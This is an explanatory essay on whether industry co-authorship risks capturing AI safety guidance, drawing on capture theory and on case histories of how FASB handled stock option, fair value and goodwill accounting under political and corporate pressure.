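# Industry co-authorship and the risk of capture in AI safety guidance

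## What regulatory capture means and how AI safety guidance is written

AI safety guidance is text other than legislation that sets out how to develop or deploy artificial intelligence safely. It includes government frameworks, codes of practice, technical standards and AI companies' own published safety policies. The companies that build AI systems help write most of it, with good reason, since they know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and what a safeguard costs to run. Outsiders can learn much of this only by asking them. But the companies also bear the cost of strict rules, so they gain if the guidance is weak.

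This leaves government drafters with a dilemma. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) gives two reasons why they lack the knowledge they need. Agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists, and even a well-staffed agency lacks knowledge held inside firms, such as how users behave, how engineers tune an algorithm after release, and how managers weigh trade-offs. Officials therefore ask the companies, which, in his account, often present their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with different designs or less money will find them hard to meet. Dickinson is a law professor, and this argument supports his case for fewer laws aimed at particular technologies, but he does not conclude that officials should reject industry advice.

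### From voluntary text to legal force

AI safety guidance is written in four main ways. A government body can write a framework after asking the public for comments, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did with its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. A public authority can convene a code of practice, as the EU did for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). Independent experts wrote that code, while companies, academics and advocacy groups commented on drafts. Committees write technical standards, and company engineers often draft the text and vote on it. A company can also write its own safety framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which makes it both the author and the subject of the rules.

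Such texts have limited reach on their own. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems after their release, describes voluntary governance as a floor that binds only the signatories. These texts have more effect when a law refers to them. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one of these harmonised standards, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to comply with the duties the standard covers. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, has a similar but weaker effect. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed it as adequate. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the code spells out how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which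 set the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act relies on these instruments more heavily than was usual in earlier EU product law, gives industry a substantial role in shaping them, and leaves providers considerable discretion in applying them. A drafting group can therefore decide what a statute requires in practice without any legislature voting on the wording.

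### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though nearly everyone now associates it with him. His argument rested on the state's power to coerce. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share the money, so an industry with political strength prefers limits on entry. His example was US oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it had not had to share the money with new refiners.

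Stigler's evidence was mostly about who gained from regulation. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls (and so lost less business to trucks) and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states. This pattern is consistent with farmers and railroads influencing legislatures. But a legislature that considered only the public interest would also take road quality into account, and a correlation between interests and rules doesn't show who did what. Stigler mentions more telling evidence in passing. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that served a single railroad station to carry twice the payload of trucks that served two or more, and only the second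 group competed with the railroad.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define regulatory capture as the result or process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should then supply:

- a model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
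- evidence that policy shifted away from that benchmark and toward the industry;
- evidence that the industry acted, and meant to, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

On this definition, a rule that gives an industry what it wants proves very little. The benefit might come from coincidence, a regulator's mistake, drift inside the agency, or a rule that also serves the public well. Motive proves little either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come round to the railroads' view. The letter records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, separates plain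 cases, such as the failures of oversight before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, from cases where an agency adopts a policy that industry favours, which are much harder to diagnose.

Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may miss some real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think over-diagnosis is far more common. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, is the American case they consider closest to meeting their standard, yet even there they find proof of industry causation elusive. Such proof is likely to be even harder to find for guidance that committees draft in private.

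Defining the public interest, the benchmark for judging capture, is also a problem. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between defining it by the repeated choices of democratic majorities and by the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a workable substitute, the public interest as expressed in enacted statutes. That helps with a code written under the AI Act, which a reader can compare with the Act, but much less with a framework that a company writes on its own initiative.

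Two further distinctions from the same book matter for AI. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces a rule's net benefit but still leaves the public better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. A diluted safety code may well be a case of weak capture, and abolishing it would then make things worse. Capture is corrosive when firms make rules less demanding than the law intended or the public interest requires. Stigler worried about the reverse, rules that keep competitors out. Both worries apply to AI, and Dickinson's is close to Stigler's.

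### Input, co-authorship and information capture

Industry input means the facts, arguments or draft text that companies give to whoever writes the guidance. Co-authorship means that industry staff draft the text, vote on it or approve it. Both can improve a text and create opportunities for capture, often at the same time. A former staffer described an example to Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who used to work on preventing cybercrime. At a congressional hearing, they gave the committee useful expertise mixed with points that suited their new employer.

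*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines information capture as control over regulatory decisions that a party gains through excessive information and the burden of processing it. A US agency must by law consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule, and commenters have no obligation to be brief. A small staff has to handle a growing number of letters, meetings, follow-up memoranda and petitions. As the issues grow more technical, groups with less money can no longer afford to read the record and drop out, and the agency loses the opposition that would have exposed weak arguments. The party that can afford to stay then dominates the outcome.

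Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure and the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, count it as capture only if the industry knowingly pushes for it. A rule skewed by an honest over-supply of information would not meet their definition, though it would harm the public as much as one skewed on purpose. In AI, formal public comments alone seem unlikely to cause the kind of capture Wagner describes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that business commenters on 40 US policy proposals and requests for information cited less evidence than other commenters did at the same length. Wagner's account also covers telephone calls and private meetings, which leave no such record.

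### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about industry influence rest on evidence of participation, of movement in the text, or of outcomes.

Industry participation is easier to count than industry influence. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. These counts show that companies had the opportunity to influence guidance, but not whether they changed the text. They also miss cases where a company shaped the question before the meeting.

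A researcher can get more direct evidence of influence by comparing an early draft with the final version and checking whether the text moved toward what a given party requested. But the drafters may have already planned the change, or a neutral engineer might have recommended it, and a shrewd company asks for more than it expects to get. Tran and colleagues, citing Carpenter, similarly caution that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having influenced it. They add that large computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Comparing drafts also misses any influence that came before the first draft. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage may matter most, because it fixes what the law looks like.

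Outcomes, such as accidents, losses or frauds after a text takes effect, bear most directly on the public interest. But they arrive late and have many causes, and a bad outcome can come from the drafters' own mistake rather than from capture. Blaming the text requires estimating what would have happened under a different one. Most AI safety guidance dates from 2023 or later, so there is little of this evidence yet.

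### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can exert influence. The interviewer then invited additions to the table and asked which ways mattered most in AI policy at the time.

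Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and options policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and information management in 9. Interviewees worried that company frameworks such as Anthropic's, and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023, had in effect set the terms for later regulation, which is a form of agenda-setting. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to pay to reach the same level.

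Only one expert brought up the information overload that Wagner describes, with the many industry comments on NIST's framework as a possible case. The nine interviews that covered information management mostly concerned companies withholding information, as when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. On this evidence, drafters of AI guidance suffered more from too little information than from too much. Most interviewees who discussed the danger of capture feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

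Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, but they did not agree on a benchmark for judging this. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but it was one of 14 goals, which also included innovation and competitiveness. The sample was not random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Interview counts also measure what the experts had in mind, which can differ greatly from what changed a policy.

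In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and the revolving door to "ethics washing" and disregard of existing law. They coded 100 news articles against the list and found 249 instances. The two most common categories were influence over public discourse and knowledge, and evasion of the law. In 49 articles they also found a narrative used to justify the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

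Any overall rate for a capture mechanism would depend mostly on the mix of articles the researchers chose. Twenty-five came from a pool they had shared in their own discussion forum, which they had put together because the stories concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from searches around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but this much disagreement suggests that another team would have produced a different list.

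Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though they urge policymakers to treat the matter as an emergency. Their labels are broader than Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company that exaggerates what its product can do counts as an instance of capture whether or not any rule changed. The labels are also narrower in one respect. "Direct involvement in rulemaking" covers only involvement without legal mandate or authorisation, so a company that helps to draft a code at a regulator's invitation would seem to fall outside it.

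Interviews and news stories can show how companies try to influence guidance. Neither study could trace a clause from a company's request to a final text, or estimate what the drafters would have written without the company's involvement. News coverage also favours summits and lawsuits over the committee meetings where people settle the wording of a standard. To trace a clause, a researcher needs dated drafts, signed submissions and recorded votes, which accounting standard-setters have kept for decades.

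## Stock option accounting: an independent board under pressure from Congress

The main accounting standard setter in the United States is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973. Its rules determine how public companies report profits, assets and debts. Congress gave the power to set such rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, and the SEC delegates that power to FASB.

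FASB has seven paid, full-time members, which should keep it independent of the companies that follow its rules. Before changing a rule, it publishes an exposure draft, invites comment letters, holds hearings and debates the issue in open meetings. Companies can argue at every step and sometimes sit on an advisory task force, but only the board votes, so they supply input without being co-authors. The board came under pressure twice over employee stock options. It gave way the first time and held out the second.

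### What an option costs

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. If the share price rises above the fixed price, the employee can buy the shares for less than they are worth. Under Opinion 25, a rule that FASB's predecessor issued in 1972, companies measured the cost of an ordinary option as the market price minus the fixed price on the day of the grant. They typically set the fixed price equal to the market price, so the recorded cost was zero.

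Suppose a software company earns $100 million before any charge for options. It grants its staff 4 million options at $50 a share, the market price that day, and they must stay three years to earn them. A pricing model values each option at $15, so the grant is worth $60 million. Under Opinion 25 the company reports a profit of $100 million. If it has to expense the options, deducting their value from profit as it does salaries, it spreads the $60 million over three years and reports $80 million in the first (leaving tax aside). It has the same cash either way, but without the expense it looks more profitable than a rival that pays its staff entirely in salaries.

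The old rule, Opinion 25, also affected how companies paid people. In the background to its final standard, FASB (1995) noted that the rule usually produced a charge for options tied to performance targets but none for ordinary options that might be worth more. Compensation consultants told the board in 1992 that performance plans were much rarer as a result, and that companies already used pricing models to value options for purposes other than accounting. The second point was useful industry input, because many opponents of expensing argued that nobody could value the options reliably enough.

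### The retreat of 1994

FASB took up stock option accounting in 1984, and its members voted unanimously that options are a cost each time the question arose. The board received more than 200 letters, most of them objecting, between 1985 and 1988, and more than 450 in 1992 and early 1993. It still issued an exposure draft in June 1993 that would have required companies to disclose the fair value of options on the grant date for three years, and after that to record it as an expense.

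The draft drew 1,786 letters, about 1,000 of them form letters, and the vast majority opposed expensing ordinary options. In March 1994 the board held six days of hearings, where 73 organisations testified. Technology companies timed a rally in San Jose for the last day. The organisers' papers, the American Electronics Association's *Silicon Valley Employee Stock Option Rally* (1994), include a flyer against "7 Bureaucrats", a bus booking form and a statement of strategy. The organisers planned for television coverage to pressure the Clinton administration, which would then urge the SEC to use its influence on FASB.

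The association told its members that expensing would cut reported earnings in high technology by 35% to 50%, but did not show how it reached that figure. In FASB's illustration, which used an invented company, net income for one year fell from $479.3 million to $460.4 million, or about 4%. Both figures could be right, since a young technology company may pay its staff largely in options, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which company was considered.

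Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut was the leading opponent in Congress. A memo by McCormick (1993), *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling*, records that his bill would have directed the SEC to end a charge against earnings for options. It also quotes him conceding that FASB's approach "may be defensible" as abstract accounting theory. He objected that the approach would damage job creation and competitiveness.

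Lieberman also objected to the procedure, calling the consultation a sham in his office's press release *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options* (1993). More than two months before comments closed, FASB's vice chairman, James Leisenring, had told a Senate subcommittee that the board had already decided that options were compensation and that companies should recognise the cost. The complaint had some force. Letters could still change how the board measured the cost, but after nearly a decade of unanimous votes they were unlikely to change the main decision.

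On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution that FASB should keep the existing treatment of stock options, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*. The same day it voted 94 to 2 for a resolution urging Congress not to damage the board's objectivity by legislating accounting rules, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*. At least 82 senators must have voted for both. Neither resolution was binding. FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford, later told the finance magazine CFO that the first was "basically a warning shot". He worried more about legislation from Lieberman that would have required the SEC to redo the whole standard-setting process, which he thought would effectively put the board out of business.

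By then FASB had few allies. The six largest accounting firms had sent a joint letter expressing their concerns. According to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the board but advised it not to risk its future over the standard. In December 1994 the board gave up on requiring companies to expense options. The final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged them to do so but let them instead show in a footnote what their profit would have been with the expense included.

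FASB wrote that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector", and that it chose disclosure to end the fight, not because disclosure was the best solution. Leisenring and one other member, John Foster, dissented. Levitt later called his advice the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

This record comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The board had stated in advance what it thought good reporting required, the final text moved away from that toward what companies wanted, and the companies' own papers described how they planned to achieve this. The case is weakest in its measure of the public interest, which was the board's own view, and most senators voted against acting on that view. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because investors who read the footnotes still learned more in 1996 than they ever had under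 Opinion 25.

### Enron and the second attempt

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Its main deception was to hide debts in subsidiaries whose borrowing did not appear in the parent company's accounts, as Levitt explained in FRONTLINE's *Arthur Levitt* (2002). He also blamed political pressure, some of which he had passed on himself, for leaving accounting standards vague. Although Enron's main deception did not involve options, the scandals of 2001 and 2002 led prominent investors and politicians to argue that large option grants had given executives a motive to inflate their share prices, and the old proposal came back.

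Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also changed how FASB was funded. Until then, CFO reported, about a third of FASB's budget came from voluntary contributions by accounting firms, their professional association and some 1,000 companies. The Act replaced these with a mandatory fee on public companies, scaled to their market value, so a company that disliked a proposal could no longer stop paying.

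Companies had tried to use appointments as well as money to put pressure on FASB. In autumn 1995, according to the SEC Historical Society (2004), an association of financial executives sought to influence the choice of chairman for the foundation that governs FASB.

FASB announced a new project on options in March 2003. Within days, two California representatives, David Dreier and Anna Eshoo, introduced a bill to impose a moratorium on new rules, but it never left its subcommittee. Hundreds of technology workers rallied again in June 2004. On 20 July, the House voted 312 to 111 for a second bill, which would have allowed expensing only for a company's five highest-paid executives. The Senate did not pass it, and in December 2004 FASB issued a revised standard that required companies to expense options.

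The new fee can explain only part of this success. Beresford and FASB had both blamed the 1994 retreat mainly on the threat of legislation, which a fee on companies does not remove. Beresford thought the fee might even have made FASB more exposed to pressure from Washington, because an oversight board under the SEC would collect the money and the SEC could make trouble over the budget. The House voted to overrule FASB two years after the fee became law.

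The scandals probably mattered more, mainly because they gave the board allies. The SEC backed the board throughout. Ernst & Young, one of the big accounting firms, and the Council of Institutional Investors dropped their opposition, and nearly 300 public companies had chosen to expense options by 2003. NCEO's *Unions, FASB Oversight Panel, Pension Funds Urge Congress Not to Intervene* reported in 2004 that labour unions and pension funds had asked Congress to stay out. It also noted that the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and its senior Democrat strongly opposed the House bill, which made it very hard to pass.

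The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), FASB's international counterpart, had also decided that companies should expense options. The threat from Congress was narrower, too. Beresford described the first 2003 bill as "a surgical strike" on one rule, whereas Lieberman's legislation had endangered the whole board. Because the fee, the scandals, the international standard and the narrower threat all came within about three years, nobody can say how much each contributed to the outcome.

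### Fair value in the financial crisis

The next crisis was a harder test for the reformed board. Fair value accounting requires banks to carry certain assets at current market prices. When prices fall, a bank reports a loss, which can reduce its regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require it to hold. In 2008 the prices of many mortgage-related securities collapsed. Banks and some regulators and academics argued that the rule was forcing sales into a falling market and driving prices down further.

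In October 2008 the IASB suspended its due process and, without publishing an exposure draft, let banks reclassify some assets so that they no longer had to carry them at market prices. This spared the banks further write-downs on those assets. Listed companies in the European Union must use the IASB's standards, but EU institutions can decline to adopt one, which gave European politicians who wanted relief for their banks strong leverage over the board.

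FASB held out for longer. That same month Congress allowed the SEC to suspend fair value accounting and ordered it to study the rule's effects, and the SEC concluded that the rule had played little part in the crisis. On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not, and another member proposed a deadline. Edward Yingling, then president of the American Bankers Association, later said, "We worked that hearing." Three weeks after the hearing, FASB issued guidance that reduced the losses banks had to recognise and let them value more assets from their own estimates.

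These quotations and dates come from *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018), which treats the 2009 change as a transfer of wealth to the financial industry. It cites three studies of market reactions that together found a significant economic effect. By the paper's reasoning, a bank gained more if it already held many assets in the affected categories and had large unrealised losses on them that it could now leave out. That would mean the relief went disproportionately to the banks in the worst condition, though this is an inference from how the rules work, not a count of what each bank gained.

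In their own study of why politicians joined in, they collected the public statements of 434 House members between September 2008 and April 2009 and compared them with each member's campaign contributions and voting record. Of the 139 members who took a position, 96% criticised fair value accounting. In October 2008 the critics were mostly conservatives who saw looser accounting as an alternative to bailing out banks with public money, and links to the financial industry explained much less. By spring 2009, with the bailout already law, those links were the main factor.

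Representatives who sponsored only the second bill, which let FASB act on top executives' pay, were more liberal than the earlier sponsors but had similar industry connections. So a vote to overrule an accounting board isn't always a favour to donors. Contributions are also a poor guide to motive, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

It is harder to judge whether the public lost from the 2009 change than in the option case. If forced write-downs were deepening the crisis, relief for weak banks helped everyone who depended on them. The SEC's study is evidence against that argument. The argument is also weaker because bank supervisors had a more direct remedy. They could have temporarily relaxed capital requirements and left the reported losses visible.

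### Why a threat worked where letters failed

FASB received hundreds of hostile letters between 1985 and 1993 and published its draft regardless. It withdrew the central requirement only when opponents had a plausible way to abolish or replace the board and the SEC advised retreat. In 2009 it again gave way within weeks of a threat that Congress would act. Letters and threats arrived together in 1994, so one can't separate their effects cleanly, and the letters must have helped convince senators that opposition was broad. But secure salaries and open procedures let a board ignore letters it finds unconvincing, while giving it little protection from a legislature that may take away its job.

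In 2004 the board withstood a House majority because the SEC and the leaders of the Senate committee opposed the bill. In 1994, as Leisenring put it in CFO, the board had had "no support from anyone". The fee protected the board from its donors, but in a political fight it also needed someone with power in Washington to defend it.

Zeff (2025), in *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, describes 35 instances of such pressure since the 1940s in the United States, in Britain and at the international board, usually with explicit or implied threats. Because he collected only disputes, his cases can't show what share of standards went unchallenged. They also leave out concessions that a board makes in advance. Bischof and colleagues expect FASB to estimate the risk that Congress or the SEC will overrule it and to adjust its proposals before anyone complains. If so, the visible disputes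 would be a minority of the cases where politics shaped the text.

The board's position still faced threats after the 2009 guidance. The Accountant reported that the House Financial Services Committee had dropped an amendment that would have moved oversight of FASB from the SEC to a new regulator with influence over any standard that posed a systemic risk.

In *What did we learn from the stock compensation project?*, Beresford (1996) regretted that so many parties "chose to run to Washington" and concluded that FASB should explain early on why it takes up a project. A better explanation might have won over some of the letter writers, but it seems unlikely to have moved the technology companies, which understood the proposal well.

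### Elected politicians and an unelected board

Nobody elects FASB's members, and their decisions can change how companies pay people and how banks lend. Dreier and Eshoo both told CFO that they were doing their constitutional job. "This is a public-policy issue," Dreier said of options at a hearing. "This is not an accounting issue." Beresford (1994) had unintentionally helped the case for congressional involvement in a letter to Senator Carl Levin, which said the board had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to decide whether a standard would have the economic effects its critics predicted, or whether those effects would be good or bad. If the board can't weigh the consequences, someone else has to, and Congress is the obvious candidate.

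The companies were also right that expensing would change how they paid people. *Could Stock Options Make a Comeback?*, a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that after the 2004 standard the 250 largest US companies moved from options alone toward a mix of options and shares in their executives' long-term pay, and names the accounting change as the main cause. This finding does not cover ordinary employees or start-ups, which were the centre of Lieberman's argument. Peter Clapman of the pension fund TIAA-CREF had already argued in 2003 that a form of pay that disappears once companies have to report its cost was never a particularly good one.

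Beresford answered the democratic argument by appealing to neutrality. He told Levin that leaving a cost out of the accounts doesn't remove it and only withholds information from the people who decide where to invest, including Congress. A legislature that wants more option plans can subsidise them openly, and Lieberman's bill included a tax break for options that companies shared widely among their staff. Voters can see what such a subsidy costs and who voted for it. The threats of 1994 and 2009 changed the rules without Congress enacting a replacement, so no member had to vote for the resulting wording.

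## Goodwill accounting and who sits on the board

The companies that fought FASB over stock options wanted it to drop a rule. When FASB tried to change merger accounting a few years later, its opponents also proposed an alternative, and much of it ended up in the final standard. That alternative relies on managers' estimates, and researchers have since examined how managers used them.

### One merger, three sets of accounts

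When one company buys another, goodwill is the part of the price that exceeds the fair value of the target's identifiable assets minus its liabilities. It reflects things like reputation, or the extra profit the buyer expects from combining the businesses. Until 2001, an American company could record a merger in two ways. Under the purchase method, it recorded the target's assets at current values and the goodwill as an additional asset. It then amortised the goodwill, deducting a fixed share of it from profit each year for up to 40 years. Under pooling of interests, it added the two companies' old book values together and recorded no goodwill. Only mergers that met a list of conditions qualified for pooling.

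*The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (Ramanna, 2007) gives an example, assumed here to be in millions of dollars. A company with net assets of $1,000 million buys a smaller one for $2,000 million in shares. The target's books show net assets of $500 million, but its assets are worth $200 million more than the books say. The fair value of its net assets is therefore $700 million, and the remaining $1,300 million of the price is goodwill. In the next year the combined company earns $500 million before any charge for goodwill.

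| $ million | Pooling | Purchase, goodwill amortised over 10 years | Purchase, impairment test, no write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill recorded | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Net assets after the merger | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Charge for goodwill in the next year | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Reported profit | 500 | 370 | 500 |

The last column shows the method FASB adopted in 2001. The company keeps goodwill on its books at the original amount and records a deduction only when the goodwill is impaired, meaning that its current value has fallen below the recorded amount. As long as managers find no impairment, the company reports the same profit as under pooling, although investors can now see how much it paid. The cash flows are identical in all three columns, but companies were still willing to pay for a higher reported profit. Ramanna cites an estimate that AT&T spent between $50 million and $500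 million to make its takeover of the computer maker NCR qualify for pooling.

### How amortisation became an impairment test

The SEC's chief accountant complained in 1999 that he often saw poolings that clearly did not meet the spirit of the rules. That September, FASB published an exposure draft that would have abolished pooling and required companies to amortise goodwill over at most 20 years. About 60% of the companies that commented opposed ending pooling. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings in the spring of 2000, and at the Senate hearing only FASB supported the draft. In October several House members introduced a bill to impose a moratorium, and 13 senators asked the board to take no conclusive action.

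Meanwhile, two delegations visited FASB to argue for an impairment test without amortisation. The first, in May 2000, included the investment banks Morgan Stanley Dean Witter and Goldman Sachs, three large accounting firms and Columbia Business School. The second, in September, included Cisco, UPS, the bank Merrill Lynch and the technology lobby group TechNet. Investment banks earn fees from arranging mergers, so they had their own reason to want merger accounting to stay attractive.

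In February 2001 the board unanimously issued a revised draft, which still abolished pooling but replaced amortisation with an impairment test. About 70% of the companies that commented supported the test. Only 14% still defended pooling, and no member of Congress commented. The board issued the final standards in June.

Under the new rules, a company divides its goodwill among reporting units, which are divisions or parts of divisions with their own financial information. Managers then estimate each unit's value. The February draft required them to subtract the current value of the unit's other net assets from that estimate and treat the remainder as the current value of the goodwill. Many companies objected to the cost of valuing every asset each time and proposed using book values instead. The final standard partly accommodated them by adding an initial check, which ends the test if the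 whole unit is worth more than its book value.

The initial check can make a large difference. Suppose a unit is worth $100 million and has $35 million of goodwill on its books. Its other net assets have a book value of $40 million but are worth $75 million. Under the February draft, the goodwill is worth $25 million ($100 million minus $75 million), so the company writes off $10 million. Under the final standard, the company writes off nothing, because the unit's worth of $100 million exceeds its total book value of $75 million ($35 million plus $40 million). The unrecorded gain on the other assets offsets the loss on the goodwill.

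### Who lobbied for the test

In his thesis, later published as Ramanna (2008), Ramanna traced the companies behind this sequence. He identified 43 members of Congress who had supported pooling. On average, companies and industry associations that favoured pooling supplied 13.4% of the money these members received from political action committees, the bodies through which US companies donate, compared with 8.9% for all other members. The link held after he controlled for members' ideology and seats on the congressional committees that handled the issue. He does not treat it as proof that the money bought their positions.

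He then looked at what the same companies asked for in 2001. Of the 31 companies that had defended pooling and also commented on the revised draft, 18 wanted a test based on book values, the version closest to the final standard, and five wanted amortisation. Of the 21 companies that had opposed pooling and commented again, eight wanted the book-value test.

Companies' preferences also depended on how much leeway each version would give them. Companies with many large business segments can place goodwill in a unit whose other gains will cover a later loss, and these companies favoured the book-value test. Companies whose market value far exceeded their book value also favoured that test over amortisation. Companies whose other assets are hard to price preferred the February version, in which the value of those assets affects the result. Segments had the largest effect among the 115 companies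 in the main analysis. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above on the segment measure cut the probability of favouring amortisation by about 23 percentage points.

Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, doubted that companies had lobbied for the test to manipulate their accounts, and offered a more benign explanation. Ramanna also considers two innocent motives. Many accountants regard amortisation as arbitrary, since nobody knows how fast goodwill wears out, and some companies may have welcomed purchase accounting. He notes that neither motive explains why support rose with the room for discretion, but accepts that a company could have had several motives at once.

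Whether this was capture depends on the benchmark. Compared with the 1999 draft, the final text was closer to what companies with allies in Congress had lobbied for. But FASB had started the project largely to end pooling, and it did. Ramanna cannot rule out that the board conceded the impairment test to achieve that goal. At most this looks like weak capture, because an investor who sees $3,000 million of net assets and a large goodwill figure knows more than one who sees the $1,500 million that pooling would have shown.

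### Companies that avoided write-downs

FASB predicted that financial statements would "better reflect the underlying economics" of goodwill. Managers know more than outsiders about future cash flows, so they could use their estimates to pass that knowledge on to investors. But outsiders can hardly prove an estimate wrong, because the value of goodwill depends on what managers do next. Managers can also blame the economy if the profits never arrive.

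Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, tested both possibilities on companies whose goodwill had probably lost value. They found 124 cases between 2003 and 2006 in which a company with goodwill on its books had a market value that dropped below book value and was still below it a year later. In 86 of these cases (69%), the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

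If good private news explained the lack of write-downs, these companies should have bought back more of their shares, their executives should have bought more shares, and their share prices should have done better afterwards. If the managers' own interests explained it, these companies should more often have had bonuses or loan conditions that a write-down would threaten.

| | No write-down | Write-down |
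|---|---|---|
| Company was a net buyer of its own shares | 24% | 24% |
| Insiders were net buyers | 22% | 18% |
| Average share return over the next year | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |
| Loan conditions probably affected by goodwill | 78% | 63% |

The differences in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from chance, and the median return was slightly higher for companies that wrote goodwill down. The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. In a further analysis, chief executives who had been in office longer, and so were more likely to have made the acquisitions, also wrote off less.

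The bonus result is weaker than it looks, because a write-down reduces profit and may itself have cost some chief executives their bonus. The sample is also small and consists of companies in trouble. Ramanna and Watts defend this choice by arguing that an impairment standard matters most when goodwill is probably impaired. They found no signs that managers had private information, which does not prove that managers had none. But 69% of the companies with a market value below book value did not write down goodwill, and that is hard to reconcile with FASB's prediction.

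Some evidence also supports the opposite reading. Ramanna cites two early studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found that share prices fell when companies wrote down goodwill. Both concluded that the standard was beneficial on balance because the write-downs gave investors new information. Ramanna replies that investors may be reacting to evidence of bad management, and that research on recorded write-downs leaves out the ones that companies avoided. The two findings are compatible, because recorded write-downs can inform investors while companies avoid many others that they should make.

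### FASB reopens the question

FASB asked for comments on goodwill again in July 2019 and tentatively decided in December 2020 to bring back amortisation, according to BDO's *FASB removes project on subsequent accounting for goodwill from technical agenda* (2022). On 15 June 2022, it voted unanimously to drop the project. *In a surprising move FASB drops project on subsequent accounting of goodwill* (Lugo, 2022) reported that members were not convinced the change would improve matters, because investors had told them the benefits would be marginal. "I think you need a case for change," said the chair, Richard Jones.

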